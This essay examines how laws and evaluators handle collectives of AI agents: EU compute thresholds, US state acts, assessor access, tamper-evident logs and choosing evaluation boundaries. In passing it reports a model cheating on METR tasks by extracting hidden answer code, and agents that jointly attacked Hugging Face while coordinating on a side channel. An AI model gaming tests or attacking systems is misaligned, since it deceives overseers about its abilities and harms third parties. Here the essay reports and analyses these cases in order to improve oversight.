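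The Act also uses generality to classify models, but it defines the "performance" of an AI system as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. A provider that tests a recruitment system has to show that it works for recruitment, but not how many other things it could do. Neither kind of test therefore measures the breadth of a collective.

### Turning generality into a number

"Significant generality" is too vague for a company to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a more practical criterion based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission chose this approach because it decided that it could not list every capability a general-purpose model must have. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took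 more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language or produce images or video from text.

For many language models, a developer can estimate the figure with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

One of the Commission's example models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, just below the threshold. Another is less than a sixth of the size, with 600 million parameters, but is above the threshold because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

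The compute criterion has exceptions for models whose abilities clearly don't match their compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy. Its guidelines don't bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Unlike most researchers' definitions, the criterion doesn't compare models with humans, so it gives little information about the depth of a model's abilities.

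The Act places further duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These duties include evaluating the model, reducing the risks it poses, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from attack. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, though the provider can try to show otherwise. Because the standard is relative, the Commission expects the required level of capability to change as models improve.

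The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *Recital 111* lists criteria for this, including the number of users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can access. Annex XIII of the Act sets out the criteria in full. According to the European Commission, autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Access to tools can therefore help bring a model under the stricter rules, but the Commission still classifies the model itself.

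The compute figure leaves out much of what makes a collective capable. It counts computation used to improve a model before deployment, such as generating private training data, but not computation that agents use while doing a task. For example, the extra tokens that Anthropic's multi-agent research system uses would not bring its models closer to the threshold. When developers distil a model, which means training a new model to imitate it, they may also omit the compute used to train the original.

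### When a modifier becomes responsible

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice, the test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

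A new harness doesn't count under this criterion, because building one requires no training compute. But if a company switched Kimi K2.7 from its worst harness for office work to its best, it would change what its agent could do far more than many companies do by retraining, and it still wouldn't become the provider of a model.

A reasonable legal explanation is that the company has built a new system around an unchanged model. It may then have duties as the provider of that system. But unless the system is for a high-risk use, such as recruitment, those duties are light, and the laboratory that trained the model is still responsible for finding out what the model can do in the new harness.

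### Testing a model with the tools it will have

Providers can follow the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they meet the duties for models with systemic risk. The chapter applies to models, not AI systems. However, signatories agree that their assessments should include the system architecture and other software, including such harnesses, into which someone may integrate the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee these.

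In practice, a signatory has to test its model with a harness and tools equivalent to those it expects people to use. It should take into account integrations it is planning or considering, and those of similar models if it knows of them and can't rule out similar use of its own model. It also has to draw out at least as much of the model's capability as potential misusers could. A minimal harness like ARC Prize's Standard one would not be enough if customers could easily obtain a better one.

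Samwald and colleagues count other AI systems among a model's possible tools. Their list of potential sources of risk includes interactions with other AI systems, a tendency to collude with them, and failures to coordinate. A laboratory that followed the code carefully would therefore test its model as an orchestrator of other capable AI systems. The code is broader than the Act's definitions in this respect, because it makes the model's provider responsible but widens the boundary of what the provider tests.

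The testing requirement is limited by the word "foreseeable" and by which providers it covers. A laboratory can build a plausible set of helpers, but it can't test its model with an agent that another company will release next year. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. If every model in a collective is below that level, none of this testing is required.

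### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also starts from the model. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

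All frontier developers must publish certain information when they release a new frontier model. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The revenue test is a first step towards regulating companies, but it applies only to companies that have a frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed defined the models it covered by the cost of training as well as the amount of computation, and included some cheaper models distilled from frontier models. Amendments have since brought the act's definitions close to California's.

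The reference to affiliates shows that legislators considered adding companies together. But affiliates are companies under common ownership or control, whether or not their software interacts. Five independent companies whose agents work together every day are therefore not affiliates.

### Five components from five operators

The hypothetical collective below prepares reports on companies. Five operators each run one component, and every model is below the thresholds for the strictest duties.

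| Component | Training compute | Position of its model under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, which acts as orchestrator | 9 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, and the operator is its provider |
| Search agent, adapted from another laboratory's model | 6 × 10²⁴ for the original and 1 × 10²⁴ for the changes | General-purpose, but the original laboratory remains the provider |
| Document reader | 8 × 10²² | Below the criterion, and too narrow to be an exception |
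| Programmer | 5 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, and the operator is its provider |
| Transcriber of recorded meetings | 1 × 10²⁴ | Above the criterion, but too narrow to count |

The planner's and programmer's operators have the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model provider. They must document how they trained and tested their models, inform companies that build on those models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. These duties apply even if they offer the models only inside their own agents. The laboratory behind the search agent's model has the same duties, but it can avoid much of the documentation if it released the model under a free and open-source licence.

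The company that adapted the search model used less than a third of the original compute, so it has no duties as a model provider. The operators of the reader and the transcriber have none either. All five may have duties as providers of AI systems, such as telling people they are dealing with a machine.

Training the five models took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Whether anyone has to add up their compute depends on how the models are connected. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that combines the weights of several models into one has to count the compute behind all of them. If a single company could merge these five, the law would presume that the result posed a systemic risk. If the models only exchange messages, they count as separate models, even if they can do just as much together. Both arrangements are well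 below the threshold in California and New York.

Each provider of a general-purpose model documents its own model, and no rule on systemic risk applies to any of them. Nobody has to test how broad the collective's abilities are, how they change when one operator updates a component, or whether the members could do something dangerous together that none could do alone.

The Act offers two partial remedies. If the planner's operator sells the reports under its own name, it could be the provider of one AI system made up of all five components. If customers use that system to screen job applicants, it would probably be high-risk, and the provider would have to manage its risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight. But these requirements concern the system's intended use, not everything else it could do, and the EU's July 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

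The Commission could also try to designate the planner's model, on the grounds that its tools include four other agents. This is the most direct way for the Act to cover a collective. The Commission would have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which would be hard to argue for a fairly modest planner. If it did, the duties would fall on the planner's operator, which has no right to inspect the other four components. A collective without an orchestrator also has no obvious model to designate.

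It may be reasonable that nobody has to test this collective, because five modest agents writing company reports are unlikely to threaten the public. A duty to test every combination of agents would also be impossible to meet, since even five agents form 26 combinations of two or more. But this gap in testing becomes serious if collectives can reach dangerous capabilities that their members lack. So far there is good evidence that collectives can outperform their members, but much less that collectives of weak agents can match the most advanced models across many domains.

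### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the main rules for frontier AI should apply to companies rather than individual models. The rules would cover a company based on characteristics such as how much it spends on AI research and development. Two of their reasons are that training compute is becoming a worse guide to risk as developers get more out of models after the initial training, and that many risks come from what a company does, such as how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally before release.

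The July 2026 incident at OpenAI illustrates both points. Testing one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have shown what hundreds of them would do together. OpenAI had launched them all, held their records and could stop them. Control by one operator is a good way to decide who should have been watching the agents, although it was a poor way to decide which of them formed a collective.

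A spending test may miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, perhaps by distilling a larger company's model. A company could also avoid the test by splitting its research among several firms, although rules on affiliates should deal with the simplest versions of this. And the test could catch a large company whose AI research is mostly harmless. A regulator could address this last problem by combining the company test with one for models, as California does, but that would bring back some of the problems with compute.

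Company-based rules don't cover the five-operator collective either, because each operator could be too small to qualify. They would help if all five components ran on one large laboratory's models, since that laboratory could be required to study how its models behave together, whoever operates them. This case is important because the components of many collectives are likely to share a base model.

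For a collective with no such common supplier, legislators would have to make someone responsible. They could start from the European Commission's guidelines on consortia that have a general-purpose model developed and put it on the market. The provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, although it may be the consortium itself. A similar rule could make the orchestrator's operator responsible for a collective, which would work for the planner and its four helpers. In a market without an orchestrator, the nearest equivalent might be the company that runs the directory through which agents find one another, but that company may know little about what the agents do afterwards.

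### A contract that depended on AGI

For a time, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that AGI had been reached. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run to 2032 regardless.

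The companies revised these terms in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, so verified AGI would no longer end them.

The October announcement neither defined AGI nor specified whether the panel would examine a model, a model with OpenAI's harness, or a product that also calls other companies' services. That choice could easily have changed the panel's answer, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores later showed. A wider boundary usually raises a system's score, which would have helped OpenAI end its payments sooner, while Microsoft would have benefited from a narrower one.

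The Information reported in 2024 that an earlier agreement between the companies tied AGI to OpenAI developing systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants could perhaps apply this test without deciding where the system ends, but a company can make large profits from a product that is not general.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes an audit for definitions of AGI that trigger contracts or regulations. The audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the result, and who may revise it. Appointing an expert panel settles who certifies, but the panel still needs a definition to apply.

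The paper applies several families of definitions to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was certified only under the performance-based family. It was not certified under three others, and it could not be decided under an economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exercise illustrates the method but does not validate it. The paper also notes that a phrase such as "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions of access and effort. Such a phrase leaves the system boundary open too. A contract that depends on AGI should state which components the experts may count, in which versions, and whether they may include services that neither party controls.

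### What an assessor would need from each operator

Even if a law or contract called for a test of the five-operator collective, an assessor could not carry it out with only one operator's permission. The assessor would need three kinds of help from each operator.

| What she needs | What it lets her do | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs with matching times and task numbers | Trace a result through all five components | She sees that the planner received a false figure, but not where it came from |
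| Exact versions of models, harnesses and tools | Know what she tested, and test it again | An update halfway through changes the scores |
| Permission to rerun tasks with components removed or replaced | Measure what each component contributes | She can describe what happened, but not what would have happened otherwise |

Permission to rerun may be the hardest to obtain. Measuring Shapley values for five components requires running up to 31 groups of them, each many times. The operators would have to pay for this computation or let the assessor do so. They would also have to keep their components unchanged during the test, which a company with thousands of other customers may be unwilling to do. Some tasks, such as placing an order, have real effects, so the operators would need to provide safe copies of their services.

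An assessor can test the whole system only if every operator agrees. If five operators each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The assessor could replace a refusing operator's component with a similar one, but would then be testing a different system.

A serious test of a single model can require extensive access. Under the terms Samwald and colleagues drafted for the EU's code of practice, evaluators should receive, where appropriate, the model's internal activations, its written reasoning, its system prompt and a version with the fewest safety restrictions. They should also have enough computing power to repeat their tests. Under the code, 20 working days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Independent evaluators are entitled to similar access, and the laboratory may not store or analyse their test material without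 permission.

These terms bind one laboratory at a time. In the five-operator collective, the planner would send parts of each confidential test question to four other companies, any of which might keep them, so all five would have to make the same promise. The companies might also be competitors, and reluctant to give close access to an evaluator who has seen their rivals' systems.

Evaluators who work inside one laboratory can avoid some of these difficulties, but they see only that laboratory's records. METR's investigators could reconstruct much of the July 2026 incident because OpenAI held the records of all the agents. If five companies had run the agents, investigators at one of them would have found its own agents' reasoning and the messages those agents exchanged with outsiders. They would not have known why the other agents acted as they did or what those agents said to one another.

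Public authorities have stronger powers than invited evaluators. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can demand information from them and evaluate their models. It could make demands of several providers at once. But in the invented collective, these powers would not cover the document reader or the transcriber, because neither contains a general-purpose model. National authorities may have other powers over those two as AI systems, so a full investigation would probably need several authorities to work together.

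### Why monitoring a market requires a central record

Investigating a known collective is easier than noticing an unknown one. To monitor a market of agents, for example by mapping which of them interact, someone has to recognise the same agent in different companies' logs. The planner's operator might record the document reader as "vendor 12", while the programmer's operator records it by network address. Neither log records that these are the same agent, or who owns it.

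Operators could compare records in pairs, but five operators form 10 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Not every pair would need to compare records, but without a common record nobody knows in advance which pairs should.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose a central directory. To enter the market, each agent would need an unforgeable identifier linked to its owner's verified legal identity. The rule would also cover agents that other agents create, because an orchestrator could otherwise create unregistered helpers in the middle of a task.

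They would also have the market record transactions and decisions in a log that agents can only add to. Each entry would carry a short digital fingerprint, calculated from its own content and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(content of entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

A hash is a calculation whose result, called a fingerprint, changes unpredictably when its input changes. If the document reader's operator altered an embarrassing entry, that entry's fingerprint and all later ones would no longer match others' copies. With these records, an investigator could trace a false figure back through the agents that passed it on.

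The log protects entries from later changes but can't show that they were true or complete when agents made them. It also misses anything outside the market, on channels like the message board that the agents in the Hugging Face attack shared. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep the market in a controlled environment partly for this reason, though they accept that agents are useful only if the agents can affect the outside world.

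A central record would also concentrate commercial secrets in one place and make whoever ran it very powerful. The paper warns that centralised oversight of large collectives may not be possible, and calls for a balance between centralised and decentralised control. Companies could keep their detailed logs themselves and give the directory only identities, owners and fingerprints. A regulator who saw something suspicious would know which companies to ask and could check whether they had altered their records. The regulator would still need legal authority to read the logs and make the companies rerun the task.

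## How can the same system be assessed at several boundaries?

An assessor with full access to a collective still has to decide how much of it to count. There may be no single correct answer, because people want assessments for different purposes. She could start from the decision that the result will inform and choose a boundary to suit it. INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation, gives similar advice to evaluators with limited time and money. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises INESIA's advice that evaluators should establish which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step.

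*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) attributes much of the confusion about benchmarks to treating different purposes as interchangeable. A developer wants to know whether her latest change broke anything, so a sudden drop in the score matters more to her than its level. A customer choosing between models needs a ranking, and a scientist wants to measure an abstract ability such as reasoning. These purposes can also require different system boundaries.

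### Choosing the boundary by the decision

Two models being compared should run in the same harness, with the same tools and budget. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, does this with 14 models, in a harness that has no prompts or retry rules written for a particular model. It avoids commercial harnesses such as Claude Code because companies keep changing them, and nobody could reproduce a score after an update. As evidence that its harness doesn't favour Anthropic's models, *Claw-Eval* reports that the harness rejected a smaller share of tool calls from three other companies' models than from Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that other models can use the tool format, but the harness's memory management might still suit some models better than others. A careful comparison would use two or three harnesses, since Zhang and colleagues found that changing the harness can reverse a ranking.

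Tools can also hide the difference between models. If a good search tool finds the answer, a weak model and a strong one may score the same. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) mentions this problem when discussing its biology tests.

Predicting what a product will do requires testing the whole product. The main reason, given in Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), is that people use applications built on models and encounter both the features and the risks there. A bank deciding whether to use agents A to D for its financial reports should test all four together, in the versions it will run, on real filings. Burnell and colleagues consider such tests essential before deployment, even for a system with a good cognitive profile. The number of agents matters little for this decision, because what the bank wants is an accurate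 report. Wang, Hao and colleagues' *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of AI systems that build things such as software and posters, likewise uses the finished artifact as its unit of analysis.

If the bank's staff check reports before publication, they belong inside this boundary too. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, someone who approves only the overall plan can't catch an error in a later step, and someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The bank should therefore plant errors, have its checker work at her usual point in the process, and measure how many she finds.

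Judging what harm someone could do with AI may require a boundary wider than any single product, because a malicious person can combine whatever is available.

To assign responsibility, an investigator has to find every operator who could have prevented the outcome. Suppose again that C's misreading of a table led to a false profit figure. The investigator can correct C's output and rerun the later steps. If the report is then correct, the false figure depended on C's error. She can then restore the error and have A compare its figure with the company's published accounts. If A catches the mistake, A's operator could also have prevented the false figure. The law or the operators' contracts determine how to divide the blame between them. A component's share of the performance can't settle this, because an operator whose agent did most of the work may have done nothing wrong.

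### One system at five boundaries

In an invented example, an assessor tests a system in ten domains and widens the boundary one layer at a time. At the "model alone" boundary, a minimal program sends the model a question and records its answer.

| What the boundary includes | Domains passed | Domains added | Who might need this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 | Writing, mathematics, law, history, translation | A laboratory checking what training taught the model |
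| Model and harness | 7 | Long projects, remembering earlier sessions | A developer choosing a model for her own product |
| The above and tools | 8 | Data analysis | A customer buying the product as sold |
| The above and other operators' agents | 9 | Medical imaging | A customer who will connect it to outside services |
| The above and human specialists | 10 | Negotiation | A client paying for finished work, whoever does it |

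If passing eight domains makes a system general, this one is general only with its tools. The last row is poor evidence of AGI because people do the negotiating, though that may not matter to a client who only wants the work done.

It is tempting to conclude from the table that the harness is worth two domains and each later layer one. But those figures depend on the order in which the assessor added the layers. Suppose the five extra domains have these requirements:

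- Remembering earlier sessions requires the harness.
- Long projects require either the harness or people to keep track of the work.
- Data analysis requires either people or the harness and tools together.
- Medical imaging requires either people or the harness and the other operators' agents together.
- Negotiation requires people.

The assessor can now work out how many domains each layer adds when it joins.

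| Layer | Harness, tools, agents, people | Tools, agents, harness, people | People, harness, tools, agents | Average over all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.83 |
| Tools | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Other operators' agents | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Human specialists | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.83 |

The system passes ten domains whatever order the assessor adds the parts in. But the harness gets credit for four of the five extra domains if the assessor adds it after the tools and agents, and for only one if people are added first. The averages in the last column are Shapley values, which don't depend on any one order but do depend on the boundary. If the assessor leaves people out, the average credit for tools rises from 0.17 to 0.5, because no other part can do the data analysis.

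A count of the domains a system passes also hides changes in performance within a domain. Tools might raise the mathematics score from 75% to 95% without changing that count, so the assessor should publish the scores as well.

### Could a company choose the boundary that suits it?

The best argument against movable boundaries is that they let an interested party choose its answer. The company in the example could accurately tell investors that its system passes ten domains and a regulator that its model passes five. A claim to generality would also be hard to refute, because a company whose system failed at one boundary could add a component and try again. Reynolds avoids these problems by always drawing the boundary around a single model. A fixed unit also makes results easier to compare between companies and over time.

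The assessor must declare the decision, the boundary and the pass mark before testing, then publish every result. Reynolds proposes a similar precaution for his own tests. A laboratory would publicly register the kinds of disruption it plans to use, draw a random selection for each evaluation, and reveal the random seeds only afterwards. The laboratory would then know roughly what to expect but couldn't prepare for the exact tests.

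Evaluators who choose a system boundary after testing can pick the one that gives a convenient number, and the same is true of scoring rules. In June 2026, METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, which was its standard rule, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR regarded none of these figures as a robust measurement, but a company with no prior rule could have advertised the largest.

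Even if a company must declare the boundary in advance, it can first test privately at all five boundaries and then declare the one that gives the best result. The person who will rely on the result should therefore choose the boundary, and the company should disclose its earlier tests.

A fixed boundary prevents some of this selection, but the resulting assessment can be the wrong one for the decision. A hospital that knew only that the model passed five domains would underestimate a product that passed eight. Reynolds' unit is suitable for finding out what a model can do with little help. Choosing the boundary to suit the decision also has a drawback, because someone who only wants to know whether AGI has arrived gets five answers.

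### What a boundary report should contain

A reader should be able to tell what the assessor tested and whether a different boundary would have changed the result. A report for a consultancy that wants to use the invented system on client projects might contain these entries.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to use the system for client projects |
| Components and versions | Exact versions of the model, harness and outside agents, with test dates |
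| Operators | One company runs the model, harness and tools, another runs the imaging agent, and the consultancy employs the specialists |
| Tools | Code interpreter and file search, without web access |
| Human hours and tasks | 12 hours of negotiation, and no help in other domains |
| Budget | $4,000 and 48 hours for each domain, with one attempt at each task |
| Comparator | Five analysts with the same tools and time |
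| Results with parts removed | 9 domains without people, and 7 without people, outside agents or tools |
| Results with parts replaced | 8 domains with a cheaper model in place of the original |

Names alone don't identify the components. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ask for the date of the test because a provider can silently attach an existing model name to a different model. They also ask for a digital fingerprint of the test environment's software, because developers can change the software behind a version label.

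The budget has to include the number of attempts. Two systems can both score 80% even though one answers once and the other submits the best of a hundred attempts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also recommends comparing a group of agents with a strong single agent that has the same total budget.

The entry for the comparator also needs detail. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites a review which found that published comparisons between people and models routinely omit their methods. Without those details, "human level" might refer to one volunteer or to a panel of experts.

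The parts removed from a system can include instructions that people wrote. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) proposes reporting results at several strengths of harness, from an open instruction to a scripted series of steps. An agent given an open instruction has to find a method, while one given a script only has to carry out and adapt the method an engineer found. Results at both ends would help a reader see how much of the planning people had done before the test began.

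The results also need margins of error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute for ISED, Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If the pass mark is 80%, the assessor can't be sure that the model passes the domain. The count of eight domains in the invented case could be uncertain for the same reason. The institute also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

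### What current reports leave out

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reports that differed by about ten points on the same programming benchmark, for nominally the same model. The reports used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading they couldn't tell whether the scores were comparable. They examined twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks and scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for disclosure in each of five areas. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for the four on simpler tests. None of the eight disclosed the cost of running the models or gave a fingerprint of its test environment. One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, and several of the papers are years old, so the audit is better evidence about the reporting habits researchers inherited than about reports from 2026.

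METR's report on Sol is more informative than most of those papers. It identifies the model versions OpenAI supplied, the type of harness, the tasks and the effect of each scoring rule. It also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. But it gives no token budget, list of tools or results from a second harness. METR believes that the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so running the tasks in a second harness with different prompts could have shown how much of the cheating to attribute to Sol.

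Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on the model's hacking ability, compares Astra with Sol on the same version of a benchmark. It finds that successful runs cost substantially less with Astra if both models have the same price per token. Assuming equal prices suits a comparison of the models, because the difference in cost then shows which one needs fewer tokens, but a customer would need the actual prices to know which one is cheaper to use.

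Laboratories still attach most safety ratings to models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol and two smaller models High for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. OpenAI comes closer to stating a boundary when it explains Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity, writing that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step. This description includes tools and excludes step-by-step human direction, but it doesn't specify the tools or the access.

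OpenAI has also published scores for one product at two boundaries. According to the trade publication R&D World, Sol scored 88.8 on one test as a single model and 91.9 in "ultra mode", where it hands parts of the work to subagents. The previous model, GPT-5.5, had scored 88.0, so replacing the model raised the score by 0.8 points and adding subagents raised it by another 3.1. To interpret the larger gain, an assessor would need to know how much extra computation the subagents used, which can be hard to establish from outside. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents, found that OpenAI did not disclose the token budgets behind its reasoning settings.

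Government institutes have begun to address whole systems. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that in February 2026 their international network agreed on principles such as reproducibility but was still discussing how to extend evaluation from models to systems. By July, the network had completed its first guidance for independent evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026), and it plans to focus particularly on agents in its next round.

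Existing guidance barely covers systems with several operators. The Canadian institute asks for the system's version and settings but not who runs each component or how many hours people worked. The minimum standard in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* covers subagents, retries, costs and human interventions but also leaves out the operators. If a report doesn't name them, readers can't tell whose update might make the result obsolete.

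### Dangerous capability beyond a single product

A customer usually wants to know what a product can do as sold. Someone who intends harm can also copy one product's output into another, run a model that anyone can download, and do part of the work himself. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), several moderate abilities may support effective action when someone combines them in a suitable workflow, so assessors should examine how abilities interact as well as testing each one. The combination can be harmful without being general, since some kinds of harm don't require excellence in every domain.

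A regulator concerned about misuse wants to know what a person with a given level of skill could do with AI but not without it. The boundary for the regulator's decision therefore has to include the malicious person, unlike the boundary for a claim about AGI.

Let *P* be the models, tools and services already available to such a person, and *H*(*P*) the set of harms he could bring about with them. A new model *x* adds

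*H*(*P* ∪ {*x*}) \ *H*(*P*)

These are the harms that become possible only when the new model is combined with what is already available. Meta's report on its Code World Model takes a step towards this measure by comparing the model with other open models, which anyone could already download. On the biology and chemistry tests, Code World Model consistently did no better than open models of similar ability. A part that is no better than existing parts at any step is unlikely to make a new combination work, so this result is reassuring to the extent that the tests cover the abilities that matter.

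Assessing only what each release adds can also hide the total. If ten developers each release a model that adds a little, every release may look acceptable while *H*(*P*) grows considerably.

A wider boundary can make the answer more or less alarming. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns that leaving out how agents interact can lead to underestimates or overestimates of risk. An assessor who tested each part separately and assumed that the parts would work together might overestimate the danger, because the handoffs could fail or one provider's monitoring could stop the attempt.

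*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) assigns risk levels according to what a system can do, how accessible it is, and how serious the consequences could be. The level depends on context, and the paper presents the scheme as a rough guide without validated scores. Under this scheme, a model's risk could rise without any change to the model if someone else released a tool that supplied what it lacked.

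Nobody can yet estimate the total from published tests. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for testing dangerous capabilities, describes the closest work as specific to one vendor, limited to one capability, or reported in separate measurements that nobody can combine into a single profile. An assessor can't test every combination, but she can specify a person's skill, money and time, and list the parts available on a given date. A government institute is better placed to do this than any one developer, because several laboratories could give it confidential results. The Canadian institute recommends sharing different amounts of detail with the public, trusted bodies and developers. A public report could then state the boundary and the conclusion without explaining how to combine the parts.
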